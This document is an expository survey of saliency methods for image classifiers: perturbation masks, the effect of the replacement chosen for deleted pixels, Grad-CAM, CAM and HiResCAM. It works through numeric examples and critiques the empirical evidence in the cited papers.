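Even a perfect search for the smallest region could mislead if it returned only one of several regions that would each be enough. Shitole and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch with three different regions, each of which alone leads the classifier to predict "goldfinch" confidently. Their figures for how common this is are inconsistent. They report an average of 1.87 non-overlapping regions per image and say that the most frequent number is two, but their breakdown has exactly one region for 79% of images.

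Chockler and colleagues report consistent counts for a ResNet-50 on 3,923 ImageNet images. Their tool, MULTEX, uncovers a small disc of the image at a random place, enlarges or moves it until the network gives its original answer, then trims away the parts the network does not need for that answer. Repeating this from many starting points makes local search's tendency to get stuck in local optima useful, since each optimum may be another explanation.

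| What a region must achieve on its own | Images with one region | Images with two or more separate regions |
|---|---|---|
| Same top class, with at least 90% of the original confidence | 2,052 | 1,871 (48%) |
| Same top class at any confidence | 333 | 3,590 (92%) |

Multiple explanations are therefore common, but how common depends heavily on the standard. These are also lower bounds, because the search can miss regions.

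In one of their examples, ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two of the sufficient regions contained part of the racket, and each gave a confidence of about 0.23. Another contained part of the player's shorts and gave 0.25. Someone who saw only one of the racket regions would have no reason to suspect that the classifier also responded to the shorts, and could miss this fault.

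The deletion game avoids part of this problem because it has to destroy all the alternatives, as with the two dogs. But it can also have more than one answer. Suppose a picture shows three birds, and the network answers "bird" whenever it can see both the head and the wing of at least one. If all these parts are the same size, the preservation game has three equally small solutions, one for each bird. The deletion game has eight, because it can remove either the head or the wing of each bird. A mask over the three heads would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the wings matter just as much.

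A single mask thus doesn't show how the regions combine, such as which ones can replace each other and which ones the network needs together. Shitole and colleagues propose showing this as a graph. It starts with up to three different sufficient regions and shows the network's confidence as patches are removed one at a time. The graph shows much more than a heatmap but takes longer to read.

### Reusing the masks with other replacements

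To test whether their masks depended on artefacts, Fong and Vedaldi blurred each mask further, then made it binary by deleting every pixel whose mask value fell below a cut-off. This removes the fine patterns that an artefact would need. They applied the simplified masks to 5,000 ImageNet images with all three replacements (blur, constant colour and noise), although the search had used only blur. As they raised the cut-off, GoogLeNet's probability for the class fell quickly under all three.

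This is good evidence against masks like the swirls on the espresso cup, which would probably not survive such coarse treatment. It is weaker evidence that the masks cover the right region, because raising the cut-off deletes more of the image, and deleting enough of any image will lower the score. Comparing the masks with discs of the same size at the centre of the image would be more informative, since photographs often have their subject there. The constant-colour and noise results are weaker still, because these replacements can change a network's prediction wherever they are placed.

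### Confidence in scattered pixels

Smooth masks rule out fine patterns, but a network may depend on fine patterns in unedited images. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for minimal sets of pixels that kept a network confident after replacing all the others with the average value. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, the sets that kept confidence at 99% took up less than 5% of the image on average and looked like meaningless specks.

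Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, needed only 9% of an image's pixels on average to be at least 90% confident. For a pizza, those pixels lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence where people see nothing relevant. They argue that the specks are real statistical signals in the data, unlike adversarial patterns, which someone has to add to an image. In their main test, they trained new networks on the specks alone. The table gives the results for ResNet18, another convolutional network, on CIFAR-10.

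| Who classifies | What they see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on full images | Full images | 95.2% |
| Network trained on full images | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| New network trained on selected pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| New network trained on random pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |
| Second network trained on full images | 5% selected with the first network | 25.8% |
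| People (four participants, 100 images) | Selected 5% of pixels | 19.2% |

The third row is the main evidence that the specks carry a real signal. However, the selection procedure used the first network's answer to decide which pixels to keep, so the positions of those pixels may reveal that answer, and a new network could learn to read it from them. The comparison with random pixels does not rule this out. In the fifth row, a second copy of the same design could make little use of the specks, which suggests that a set of specks describes one trained network much better than the image.

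Carter and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation of a network that relies on scattered pixels should look nonsensical, and that a method that favours sensible-looking regions may mislead people about what the network does. This is a serious challenge to meaningful perturbation, because its coarse grid and smoothness penalty rule out masks made of scattered pixels, so the mask would show a smooth patch even if the network relied on specks.

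But even if specks on a flat background are enough for a network to predict "ship", the network may still depend mainly on the ship in the full picture, because such images are unlike any photograph in the training set. Different search procedures also found different sets of specks for the same networks, some of them mostly along the edges of the image. Since there are many such sets, deleting one from an intact photograph might change very little. The deletion game tests this kind of change, which is a reason to prefer it for explaining an ordinary prediction. The result with the specks still shows that a smooth mask does not prove that the network uses the evidence a person would.

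### Grey, black and blur are unusual too

Every mask depends on the assumption that the replacement removes evidence without adding any. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested this by blacking out 16 by 16 pixel patches in ImageNet photographs. As more patches were blacked out, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which are reasonable descriptions of a picture full of black squares. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and with a quarter of the image blacked out, most had little to do with the original class.

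The bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues used eight replacement colours with LIME, which scores image regions by masking combinations of them. For the ResNet-50, the top regions under two different colours agreed hardly more than randomly selected regions would.

They recommend vision transformers, which cut the image into squares and process each as a separate item called a token. Leaving out a token deletes its square, so nothing has to be put in its place. In their tests, a transformer with tokens left out mostly kept its original answer or gave a related one. A convolutional network can't skip squares this way because its filters slide over a complete grid. Retraining it on images with missing patches reduces the bias, but the explanation then describes the retrained network, not the original.

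How much of this applies to meaningful perturbation is uncertain. Jain and colleagues report similar conclusions for the other replacements they tried, but a scatter of black squares has far more hard edges than one soft, blurred patch. Shitole and colleagues found that fewer patches were enough when the rest of the image was blurred than when it was black. They suspect that black creates false boundaries that lower the score. Blurring may also leave some of the evidence in place, such as the colour of the sky behind an aeroplane. Blur is probably the better replacement, but its advantage may come partly from deleting less.

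### Filling the hole with a plausible picture

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, propose to fill the deleted region with content that could plausibly have been there. The idea is to treat the region $r$ as unseen and average the classifier's answer over everything that might fill it, given the rest of the image:

$$p(c\mid x_{\setminus r})=\mathbb E_{x_r\sim p(x_r\mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[p(c\mid x_{\setminus r},x_r)\big]$$

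Nobody knows the true distribution of possible fillings, so FIDO approximates it with a generative network trained to complete pictures. It gives each mask cell a probability instead of a fixed value. At each step, it draws a batch of masks from these probabilities, fills the holes with the generator, and adjusts the probabilities according to the classifier's response. This takes about a minute per image.

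Chang and colleagues saw more artefacts in the deletion game than in the preservation game. They suspect that deletion is too easy, because an edit can lower one class's score by raising the score of any of the other 999. Fong and Vedaldi had preferred deletion because its heatmaps looked better, so the two groups drew conflicting advice from looking at examples. The way removed pixels are replaced may be one reason for the conflict, and FIDO's weaker smoothness constraints may be another.

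Chang and colleagues' evidence for fewer artefacts is mixed. On 1,971 images, the share of the mask outside the annotated box around the object was lowest for their best generator. But this measures localisation, so if a mask correctly marked the tracks under a train, the tracks would count as an artefact. In another test, they removed pixels from 1,533 images in order of importance, and with the FIDO masks the fewest pixels had to be removed to lower the score by a given amount. The generator that helped find the masks also filled the holes in this test, which favours the FIDO masks. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that FIDO masks made with two other filling methods also beat those made with blur, average colour and noise.

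Infilling also changes what the mask measures. If the mask removes a dog's head and leaves the body, a good generator will probably paint a new head. The score then hardly falls, and the head looks unimportant even if the classifier relied on it heavily. If the mask removes a train and leaves the tracks, the generator may put a train back. The mask therefore measures how much a region adds to what the rest of the picture implies. That is a sensible thing to measure, but a crude deletion may better show which pixels drove the score. Infilling also makes the explanation depend on a second network, with its own training data and mistakes.

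Generated edits raise a related problem when they can alter the whole picture. If the background changes along with the dog, we cannot tell which change affected the score. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues argued at ICLR 2025 that such edits allow explicit conclusions only if the method confines them to a chosen region.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that masking is less informative when a classifier reports no tumour, because there is no tumour to cover. A more useful explanation in that case is a generated image, similar to the original, that the classifier would label differently.

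### Learned and sampled masks

Dabkowski and Gal's masking network predicts a mask in one pass, so it has less opportunity than a 300-step search to fit an artefact to a particular image. But the mask may reflect the masking network's tendencies as well as the classifier's. Chang and colleagues found that, in a picture of a goose, the masking network marked a coarse area around the central object.

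Other methods instead examine thousands of masks for each image. *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* (CVPR 2026) introduces the Metropolis-Hastings explainer, which searches for masks that reproduce the network's original confidence. Most methods search for the highest score. If the full image gets 0.60, a region that gets 0.95 alone is a poor match because it leaves out whatever lowered the score.

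The method starts from a random mask of 8 by 8 cells and repeatedly proposes a changed version. It rejects any proposal whose score differs from the original by 0.1 or more. Among the rest, it accepts a closer match more readily, with a probability that depends on

$$\frac{e^{-d_{\text{new}}}}{e^{-d_{\text{old}}}}$$

where $d$ is the distance from the original score, and a correction allows for changes that the method proposes more often than others. Since $d_{\text{new}}$ is below 0.1, this ratio is always above 0.90, so the fixed limit seems to do most of the selecting. After 4,000 rounds, the heatmap is the sum of the accepted masks, each weighted by its score.

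Relaxing the limit improved localisation, but the classifier's confidence on the selected regions matched its original confidence less closely. The method also multiplies the image by the mask, which turns deleted pixels a constant colour, so the concerns about missingness bias apply to it too.

Sampling many masks can reveal multiple explanations, but adding the masks into one heatmap can hide them again. Suppose either of two dogs is enough to reproduce the score. The accepted masks will show the left dog, the right dog or both, and the heatmap will mark the two dogs equally. If the network needs both dogs, every accepted mask will show both, and the heatmap will again mark them equally. Once rescaled for display, the two heatmaps look the same, so a reader needs the individual masks to distinguish the two cases.

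The search is also slow, because each proposal depends on the last accepted mask and the standard version tests proposals one at a time. On a V100 graphics card, an explanation took 61.5 seconds on average, compared with 0.116 seconds for Grad-CAM.

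## How does Grad-CAM turn gradients into a heatmap?

Grad-CAM leaves the image as it is, so it needs no search and no replacement for deleted pixels.

### From a class to a picture

The user first chooses a layer and a class, which need not be the network's top answer. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the method to a network that answers questions about pictures, and asked it what colour a fire hydrant was. The map for "red" marked the red lower part of the hydrant, and the map for "yellow" marked its yellow cap.

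A forward pass gives the feature maps $A^k$, one per channel $k$, and the logit $S_c$. The backward pass starts with a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for every other class, and runs down to the chosen layer. It gives one derivative of the logit per cell of each feature map. Grad-CAM then takes the mean of these derivatives over all $Z$ positions in the grid (global average pooling) to get the channel weight:

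$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero. This last operation is the ReLU, which most convolutional networks also use between their layers:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result is a grid as coarse as the feature maps. Bilinear interpolation enlarges it to the size of the image, filling the space between neighbouring cells with gradual transitions. Rescaling the values, usually to between 0 and 1, then prepares the heatmap for display.

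A layer with two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells is enough to follow the arithmetic:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^2}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.4\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The channel weights are 1/4 = 0.25 and −0.4/4 = −0.1. The weighted sum and the final map are

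$$0.25\,A^1-0.1\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad L^c=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The derivative at the bottom-right cell is zero in both channels, but the cell ends up as bright as the top-left one because averaging gives every cell in a channel the same weight.

Selvaraju and colleagues describe the channel weight as a "partial linearization" of the network. Simonyan and colleagues approximated the whole network, down to the pixels, with a linear function, while Grad-CAM does this only for the layers above the chosen one. Grad-CAM also multiplies the gradient by the activations, so it resembles the "gradient × pixel" column of the two-pixel example more than the gradient alone.

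Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a partial backward pass that skips the many convolutional layers below the chosen one. Selvaraju and colleagues say this is typically an order of magnitude more efficient than classifying many edited copies of the image. A map for a second class needs only another partial backward pass, since the feature maps stay the same.

### The older method inside Grad-CAM

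Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping, or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, developed for networks that end in a particular way. Such a network replaces each of its last feature maps by its mean, and a single linear layer then computes each logit as a weighted sum of these means:

$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k\Big)$$

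Here $w_k^c$ is the weight the network learned for channel $k$ and class $c$. Zhou and colleagues set the constant term of the linear layer to zero, which hardly affected accuracy. The second form only changes the order of the sums. The expression in brackets is the CAM map. Its mean over all grid positions is the logit, so the map divides the whole logit among those positions.

Grad-CAM gives the same map for such a network. The activation $A_{ij}^k$ occurs exactly once in the formula, multiplied by $w_k^c/Z$, so that

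$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}=\frac{w_k^c}{Z}\quad\text{at every position, and therefore}\quad \alpha_k^c=\frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the CAM map divided by the number of cells. Rescaling the map for display removes this constant factor.

Suppose the two feature maps above came from a network of this kind, with class weights of 1 and −0.4. Their means are 2 and 0.5, so the logit is 1 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.8. The derivative is 0.25 in every cell of the first map and −0.1 in every cell of the second, so the channel weights are the same as before. The four values before the ReLU (1, −0.2, 0 and 1) add up to the logit, and the bottom-right cell contributes as much as the top-left one. Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap for the earlier network, even though a small change to the bottom-right cell there would not have affected the logit.

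Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among the networks with this ending. For these networks, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer is CAM with a ReLU, and the channel weights are available from the linear layer without a backward pass.

Grad-CAM's advantage over CAM is larger for networks such as VGG and AlexNet, which have several fully connected layers after the last feature maps. To use CAM on them, Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers, add a new convolutional layer with pooling, and retrain the network. This raised the share of wrong top answers on ImageNet from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. The resulting maps also explain the rebuilt network rather than the original one.

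### Logit or probability

Grad-CAM usually starts from the gradient of the class's logit rather than its softmax probability. As the "train" and "tram" example showed, the probability also depends on the other classes. *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library pytorch_grad_cam, gives this as the reason for using the logit.

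But a region that raises all logits equally leaves every probability unchanged. It can therefore look important in a logit map without having any influence on the answer. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives the exact relation between the two maps. If $E_k$ is the logit map for class $k$ before the ReLU, the map from the probability of class $c$ is

$$E_c^{\text{prob}}=P_c\sum_{k\neq c}P_k\,(E_c-E_k)$$

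The probability map compares the chosen class with each of the other classes, giving the most weight to the most likely ones. In one of the paper's examples, using the probability keeps the map for another class from highlighting a boxer dog.

*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) also favours the probability, on the grounds that training sets targets for the probabilities and the logits are an intermediate step. But the gradient nearly vanishes when the network is confident. The derivative of a probability with respect to its own logit is $P_c(1-P_c)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.0001 at 0.9999. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) reports that Grad-CAM maps turn dark when the network's output approaches 1. Rescaling should brighten them again,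 but the formula in that paper adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, and the map stays dark once its values are smaller than this constant.

The logit is suited to finding what supports "train", and the probability is suited to finding what supports "train" over "tram", as long as the network is not already almost certain.

### Which layer, and how fine a grid

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer as the best compromise because it is the deepest layer that still has a spatial grid. Earlier layers have finer grids, but they respond to edges and textures that occur all over an image and aren't specific to any class. The approximation also tends to be worse in earlier layers, because a single weight per channel then has to represent the effect of more non-linear layers.

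Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps for "tiger cat" in VGG-16 and AlexNet located the cat less and less well at earlier layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps still located the cat and the dog throughout the last set of blocks, where the grid size stays constant, but failed in earlier sets with other grid sizes. The researchers judged the maps by eye and by how well they located the animals. These results are a good reason to use the last layer for finding objects, but they do not test whether its map is the most faithful.

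Grad-CAM's heatmap is coarse because it is computed from the last convolutional layer. In VGG-16, that layer has a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. GoogLeNet's 7 by 7 grid gives squares of 32 by 32 pixels, while each cell of Fong and Vedaldi's mask covers 8 by 8. A Grad-CAM heatmap can show which side of a picture mattered, and often which object, but it can't separate an eye from the fur around it if both fall within one cell.

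A coarse grid works worst for thin objects. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as starting points for training a network to outline objects, and in one failure case the network missed the bicycles. They suspect that a 14 by 14 grid was too coarse for such thin shapes. Enlarging the map does not help, because interpolation turns any single active cell into the same soft blob. The smooth outline of a Grad-CAM map therefore comes from the enlargement and does not show the shape of the evidence.

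Zhou and colleagues blamed the 7 by 7 grid for GoogLeNet's poor localisation. Their rebuilt version with a 14 by 14 grid made fewer localisation errors than the original (56.4% compared with 60.1%), even though it classified images less accurately. It also had different final layers, so the grid may not explain the whole difference.

### What the ReLU removes

Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU to keep only features that raise the class score, since they expect regions with negative values to belong to other classes. Removing the ReLU raised the localisation error of their maps from 59.65% to 74.98%.

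Part of that increase may come from rescaling. Shifting and stretching the example's signed map to run from 0 to 1 gives the neutral bottom-left cell a value of 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17. Selvaraju and colleagues drew their boxes around everything above 15% of the maximum, so this neutral cell would fall inside the box. Whatever the cause, the result supports the claim that the ReLU helps localisation, but it doesn't show whether the negative values describe the network correctly.

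In the two-map example, the top-right cell lowers the logit and the bottom-left cell has no effect, but both are zero in the final map. The difference matters to someone who wants to know why a class received a low score. Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch, therefore leaves the ReLU off by default and returns the signed values. Each signed value is still a sum over channels, so a cell where one channel contributes 5 and another −5 looks the same as a cell where no channel contributes anything.

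If every total is negative, the ReLU leaves a blank map, but this does not mean that the network ignored the image. A PyTorch forum user reported an all-zero map in the thread *GradCam*. Someone replied that most of the gradients might be negative, possibly because the output was saturated, and recommended inspecting the gradients and activations separately.

To see the negative side, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradient before averaging. In the example, the weights become −0.25 and 0.1, and the map after the ReLU is

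$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This is the part that the ordinary map discarded. Selvaraju and colleagues call such maps counterfactual explanations, and say that removing the contents of the marked regions would make the network more confident in the class. Only editing the image can confirm that prediction.

### An "airliner" with a normal cat and dog

Rescaling also hides how large the map's values were. *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020), the official example for Keras, another software library, divides each map by its own maximum, so the brightest point is always 1, whether the largest value was 10 or 0.001. The negated map above has a maximum of only 0.2, but in the finished picture its one active cell would be as bright as the strongest evidence in the ordinary map. Mucsányi and colleagues add that a single extreme value can make all the others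 look roughly equal.

Selvaraju and colleagues demonstrated the effect on VGG-16 with a photograph of a dog and a cat. The network first gave probabilities of 0.40 for "boxer" and 0.1 for "tiger cat". After they changed the photograph too slightly for people to notice, it gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ and that of "tiger cat" to 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the dog and the cat correctly.

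Selvaraju and colleagues take this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial changes. It does still locate the animals, but the two maps don't show that the network had all but ruled out both classes. They also don't show that the order of the classes reversed. "Boxer" had been about four times as probable as "tiger cat", and afterwards "tiger cat" was almost 6,000 times as probable as "boxer".

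The low probabilities also do not prove that the evidence for the animals disappeared. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and the figures imply that the "airliner" logit was about 46 higher than the "boxer" logit. The changes to the image may have lowered the "boxer" logit, raised the "airliner" logit, or both. A normal dog map fairly describes the evidence for "boxer" if that logit stayed the same, but if the logit mostly disappeared, the rescaling has hidden the loss. The rescaled map looks normal in both cases, so it shows how the evidence for a class is distributed across the image but not how strong it is.

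A common scale for all maps would preserve some of this information. *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (2024) tried this on photographs, handwritten digits and medical images. In its examples, the maps on a common scale faded as the network's confidence fell, while ordinary Grad-CAM maps did not. Selvaraju and colleagues also used the original values in one of their tests, which ruled out a class if the maximum of its map fell below a threshold. In networks of the CAM type, the original values add up to the logit. This isn't guaranteed in other networks, so the simplest safeguard is to print the logit and the probability next to every map.

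### Adding detail with Guided Grad-CAM

A Grad-CAM map may cover a cat without showing why the network chose "tiger cat" over another breed. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, an older pixel-level method. According to Captum's *attribution algorithms*, guided backpropagation computes the gradient of the score with respect to the input but lets only non-negative gradients pass back through each ReLU. This produces a sharp picture of edges and textures.

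Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, with the guided backpropagation picture. A pixel stays visible only if it is nonzero in both. For "tiger cat", the product shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes, but not the dog.

The visible region in this picture is more trustworthy than the stripes inside it. Grad-CAM determines the region, which depends on the class. The stripes come from guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that its pictures for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are almost indistinguishable. The stripes would therefore be almost as sharp in a picture made for a different class, so their appearance is weak evidence that the network used them to recognise a tiger cat.

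Draelos and Carin cite two further reasons for doubt. One group of researchers found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. Another found that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM still give convincing pictures when the network's learned settings are replaced with random ones, so both fail a check that plain Grad-CAM passes.

### Rearranging the patches of a vision transformer

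Vision transformers have no convolutional feature maps, but their tokens can take the place of the cells. The pytorch_grad_cam documentation gives an example with 145 tokens, of which 144 correspond to square patches of the image and one is a class token that collects information for the final answer. The user drops the class token and arranges the others in 12 rows of 12, in the same order as the patches in the image. Each token in this example is a list of 384 numbers. The first numbers of all the tokens form one 12 by 12 grid, the second numbers form another, and so on. These 384 grids serve as the feature maps, and both Grad-CAM formulas apply unchanged.

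Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, caution that this rearrangement is only for display. Every layer of a transformer mixes information across all patches, so a token from a late layer at the dog's position may contain much information about the rest of the picture. A cell in a late convolutional layer also draws on a wide area, but the filters tie it to its surroundings.

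The usual advice to use the last layer can also fail here. In a standard vision transformer, the classifier receives only the class token from the final layer. Changing the patch tokens at that point doesn't affect the logit, so their gradients are zero and the map can be almost blank. Users have to choose an earlier point in the network and decide whether to average the gradient over the patch tokens or take it from the class token.

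Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for one standard transformer and a single image, and these can differ visibly. Of 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Only 26 justified their version or cited earlier work that had explicitly applied the method to transformers. Unless a paper names the layer, the type of activation and how it computed the weights, readers cannot reproduce its map or know whether its authors picked the most convincing map from many.

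## Can Grad-CAM highlight regions the network did not use?

In some networks, a Grad-CAM map can highlight a region that had no influence on the class score, because Grad-CAM averages the gradients for each feature map into one weight for the whole image.

The two-map example shows this if the rest of the network is linear. The derivatives are then fixed weights, and the logit, apart from a constant term, is

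$$S_c = 1\times 4-0.4\times 2=3.2$$

The 4 is the top-left activation of the first feature map, and the 2 is the top-right activation of the second. The first map also has a 4 at the bottom right, but its weight is zero, so it doesn't affect the logit. Grad-CAM still makes that cell as bright as the top-left one. If the bottom-right activation rose to 40, the logit would stay at 3.2, but that cell of the Grad-CAM map would rise from 1 to 10. After rescaling, the top-left cell, which supports the class, would be only a tenth as bright as the bottom-right one.

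Averaging the derivatives can also hide a region that the network used. Suppose a feature map has an activation of 4 with a derivative of 1 in one cell, an activation of 2 with a derivative of −1 in another, and zeros elsewhere. The mean derivative is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the whole map zero weight, although the map contributes 4 − 2 = 2 to the logit. As Draelos and Carin point out, Grad-CAM can only keep the pattern of a feature map or reverse all its signs. A network with position-specific weights can, for example, count a feature in favour of a class at the top of the image and against it at the bottom.

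### A separate weight for every cell

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own derivative and then adds up the channels:

$$L^c_{\text{HiRes}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k\Big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell. In the example, the sum and the final map are

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&-0.8\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad L^c_{\text{HiRes}}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

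The bottom-right cell is now zero, and the values before the ReLU add up to the logit of 3.2.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights all the cells that raise the logit, and no others, in any convolutional network whose last convolutional layer feeds a single linear layer. The logit of such a network is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The derivative with respect to each activation is its weight, so each HiResCAM value before the ReLU is exactly what that cell adds to the logit. The guarantee covers only the last convolutional layer, and it does not extend to networks such as VGG, which have several fully connected layers after it.

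Without this condition, HiResCAM can miss a cell that affects the score. Suppose the later layers take one activation $a$ and compute $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a)$. The result is 1 at $a=4$ and 0 at $a=0$, so the score depends entirely on this activation. But small changes around $a=4$ have no effect, so the derivative there is zero and HiResCAM leaves the cell blank. One part of the guarantee holds for every network. If the later layers do not use a cell at all, its derivative is zero, so HiResCAM cannot mark it.

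*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* gives another derivation of HiResCAM, based on Shapley values. It treats the positions in the grid as players in a game whose payoff is the class score. A player's Shapley value is the change in the score when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the players could join. If a linear approximation around the actual activations replaces the network, each position adds the same amount in every order, and this amount is its HiResCAM value before the ReLU. The result is exact for a linear final layer, and for other networks its accuracy depends on the approximation.

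Draelos and Carin also compared the two methods on photographs of 20 kinds of object, using variants of a ResNet and a DenseNet that end in one linear layer. They measured the distance between each map and the "locations the model used". HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, which was guaranteed because the reference is the quantity HiResCAM computes. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, so its maps differed from the actual contributions in every class, but it is hard to tell from a distance alone how misleading a map would be.

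In a second comparison, Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of maps, one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM, and asked which highlighted area was bigger. Five people judged each pair. For most classes, they chose Grad-CAM more often. For dogs, they chose Grad-CAM 71% of the time and HiResCAM 14%, but for potted plants the figures were 22% and 68%. Grad-CAM therefore tends to spread beyond the cells that raised the score, but it sometimes leaves out some of them. In one photograph, the Grad-CAM map made it look as if the network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM also marked other parts of the picture.

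This can matter in medicine. Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which a network predicted lung abnormalities. Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. Draelos and Carin chose these scans as examples, so we can't tell from them how common such cases are.

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) argue in *CAMERAS* that Grad-CAM's averaging steadies the derivatives, which are so sensitive to small changes in the signal that using each one separately can produce misleading weights. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* similarly considers the feature maps more dependable than the gradients, which can be noisy or vanish in deep networks. This concern is reasonable when several non-linear layers follow the chosen one. It does not apply to networks covered by HiResCAM's guarantee, because the derivatives of the logit in those networks are the learned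 weights of the last layer and are the same for every image.

Jalwana and colleagues steady the derivatives in another way. They enlarge the image in seven steps to about 1,000 pixels a side, average the activations and the derivatives over the enlarged copies, and then multiply the two averages cell by cell. This keeps the differences between positions, but the network has to process every copy.

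### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

The two-map example is artificial, but Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, produced the same fault in a trained network. They removed the last pooling layer from the VGG-16 design, leaving 256 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells that feed three fully connected layers. In the first of these layers, they fixed the weights for the lower nine rows of the grid at zero throughout training, so no information from those rows could reach the class score.

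Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced the connections back and found that only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, could not affect the output. This area is smaller than the lower nine fourteenths of the image because the cells in the upper five rows also depend on pixels further down. The network still classified ImageNet photographs fairly well. The correct class was among its top five answers for 87.0% of the validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same design without the block. They say the loss is small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject near the centre.

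They then made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen strip. For the first set, they joined the upper part of one photograph to the lower part of another. For the second, they had an image generator draw one animal stacked on top of another, which avoids the visible seam. They measured the strength of each map in the unseen strip as

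$$\mu=100\times\frac{\lVert L_{\text{unseen}}\rVert_2}{\lVert L\rVert_2}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. A map that stays out of the strip scores 0, and one entirely inside it scores 100.

Grad-CAM scored 22.7 on the first set and 21.6 on the second. A uniform map would score 49, because the strip covers 24% of the image and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. The scores are therefore not the percentage of the map's brightness that fell in the strip. Both are well below 49, so Grad-CAM put much less weight on the strip than on the rest of the image, but any weight on the strip is an error.

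HiResCAM scored 0 on both sets, which also follows from the design because the blocked cells have a derivative of zero. The experiment is strong evidence that Grad-CAM can mark unused regions in a trained network, but it shows little about how faithful HiResCAM is in general. HiResCAM's map was blank over the lower 61% of the image, although the network could use more than half of that area.

The test images were designed to provoke the fault. An animal in the unseen strip activates the same feature maps as the visible one, so Grad-CAM highlights both when it applies the weights it derived from the visible animal. A photograph with only grass at the bottom might score lower. The scores also varied considerably between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for Grad-CAM on the first set.

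Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a much simpler network, with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, pooling, and one linear layer that does not use the lower half of the grid. The filters and remaining weights are random, as they would be before training. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive at every position where the image is not completely black, including positions in the unused half. The lower bound on this value grows with the brightness of the image at that position.

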